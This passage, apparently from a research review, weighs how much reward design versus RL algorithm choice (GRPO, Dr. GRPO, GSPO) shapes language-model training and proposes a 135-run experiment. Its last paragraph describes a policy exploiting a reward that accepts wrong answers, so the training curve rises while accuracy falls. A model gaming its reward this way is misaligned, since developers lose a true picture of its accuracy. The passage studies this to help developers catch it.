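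*Progress-SQL* (2026) found more consistent results on database queries, where one graded reward worked well with both GRPO and GSPO. This suggests that the reward doesn't depend on one particular algorithm, but testing a single reward can't show whether the reward or the algorithm matters more.

### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies crosses a strict and a flexible answer check with several algorithms on mathematics, which is the comparison that bears most directly on a run stalled by format. A suitable experiment would start with a base model that solves a fair share of its problems and vary three things:

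- **Reward:** strict, flexible, and flexible with a format bonus only for correct answers.
- **Algorithm:** GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and GRPO with dynamic sampling.
- **Starting compliance:** close to 0%, 2% and 50%, set by short warm-ups on the model's own solutions.

Running five seeds for each of the 27 combinations takes 135 runs, which is feasible for a model of one or two billion parameters. Each reward's average would come from 15 runs at each level of compliance. If the standard deviation across seeds is about two points, the standard error of the difference between two rewards would be about 0.7 points, small enough to detect most of the gaps in the table above.

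All runs should generate the same number of tokens rather than take the same number of steps, because dynamic sampling uses many times more computation per step. The researchers should score every final model both strictly and flexibly. A second model family would double the cost, but a result from Qwen alone would be hard to generalise.

The reward probably determines almost all of the result when compliance is near 0%, and the gap between rewards probably shrinks as compliance rises. At 50%, the algorithm could well matter as much as the reward.

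### Size, task and starting success

The starting success rate is the best guide to whether the reward matters more than the algorithm. The reward certainly matters more when the checker rejects every correct answer the policy writes. There is also good evidence that it does when rewards are rare but present, as in Clay and colleagues' target-string experiments, where one model learned far more from partial credit than from exact match. Even then, the effect of algorithm settings can rival that of the reward, as group size may have done in Nie and colleagues' GSM8K runs. Once a policy earns rewards regularly, changing either the reward or the algorithm typically makes a difference of a few points, and the evidence doesn't show which matters more.

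Model size has no clear effect on how much more the reward matters than the algorithm. In the search study, the gap between rewards exceeded the gap between algorithms by more at 7B than at 3B, but in trip planning it did so by about the same amount at both sizes. The comparisons that vary both reward and algorithm all use Qwen models with at most 7 billion parameters. They also all involve agents that act over many steps, where there is more to give partial credit for than in a short math answer.

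A harmful reward is usually harder to notice than a poor algorithm. When an algorithm is unstable, the reward tends to fall, so the developer can see that something is wrong. When a reward accepts wrong answers that the policy can reproduce, the policy learns them sooner with a better algorithm, and the training curve keeps rising while accuracy falls. Developers therefore have a reason to check the reward first, even where its average effect on the score is no larger than the algorithm's.
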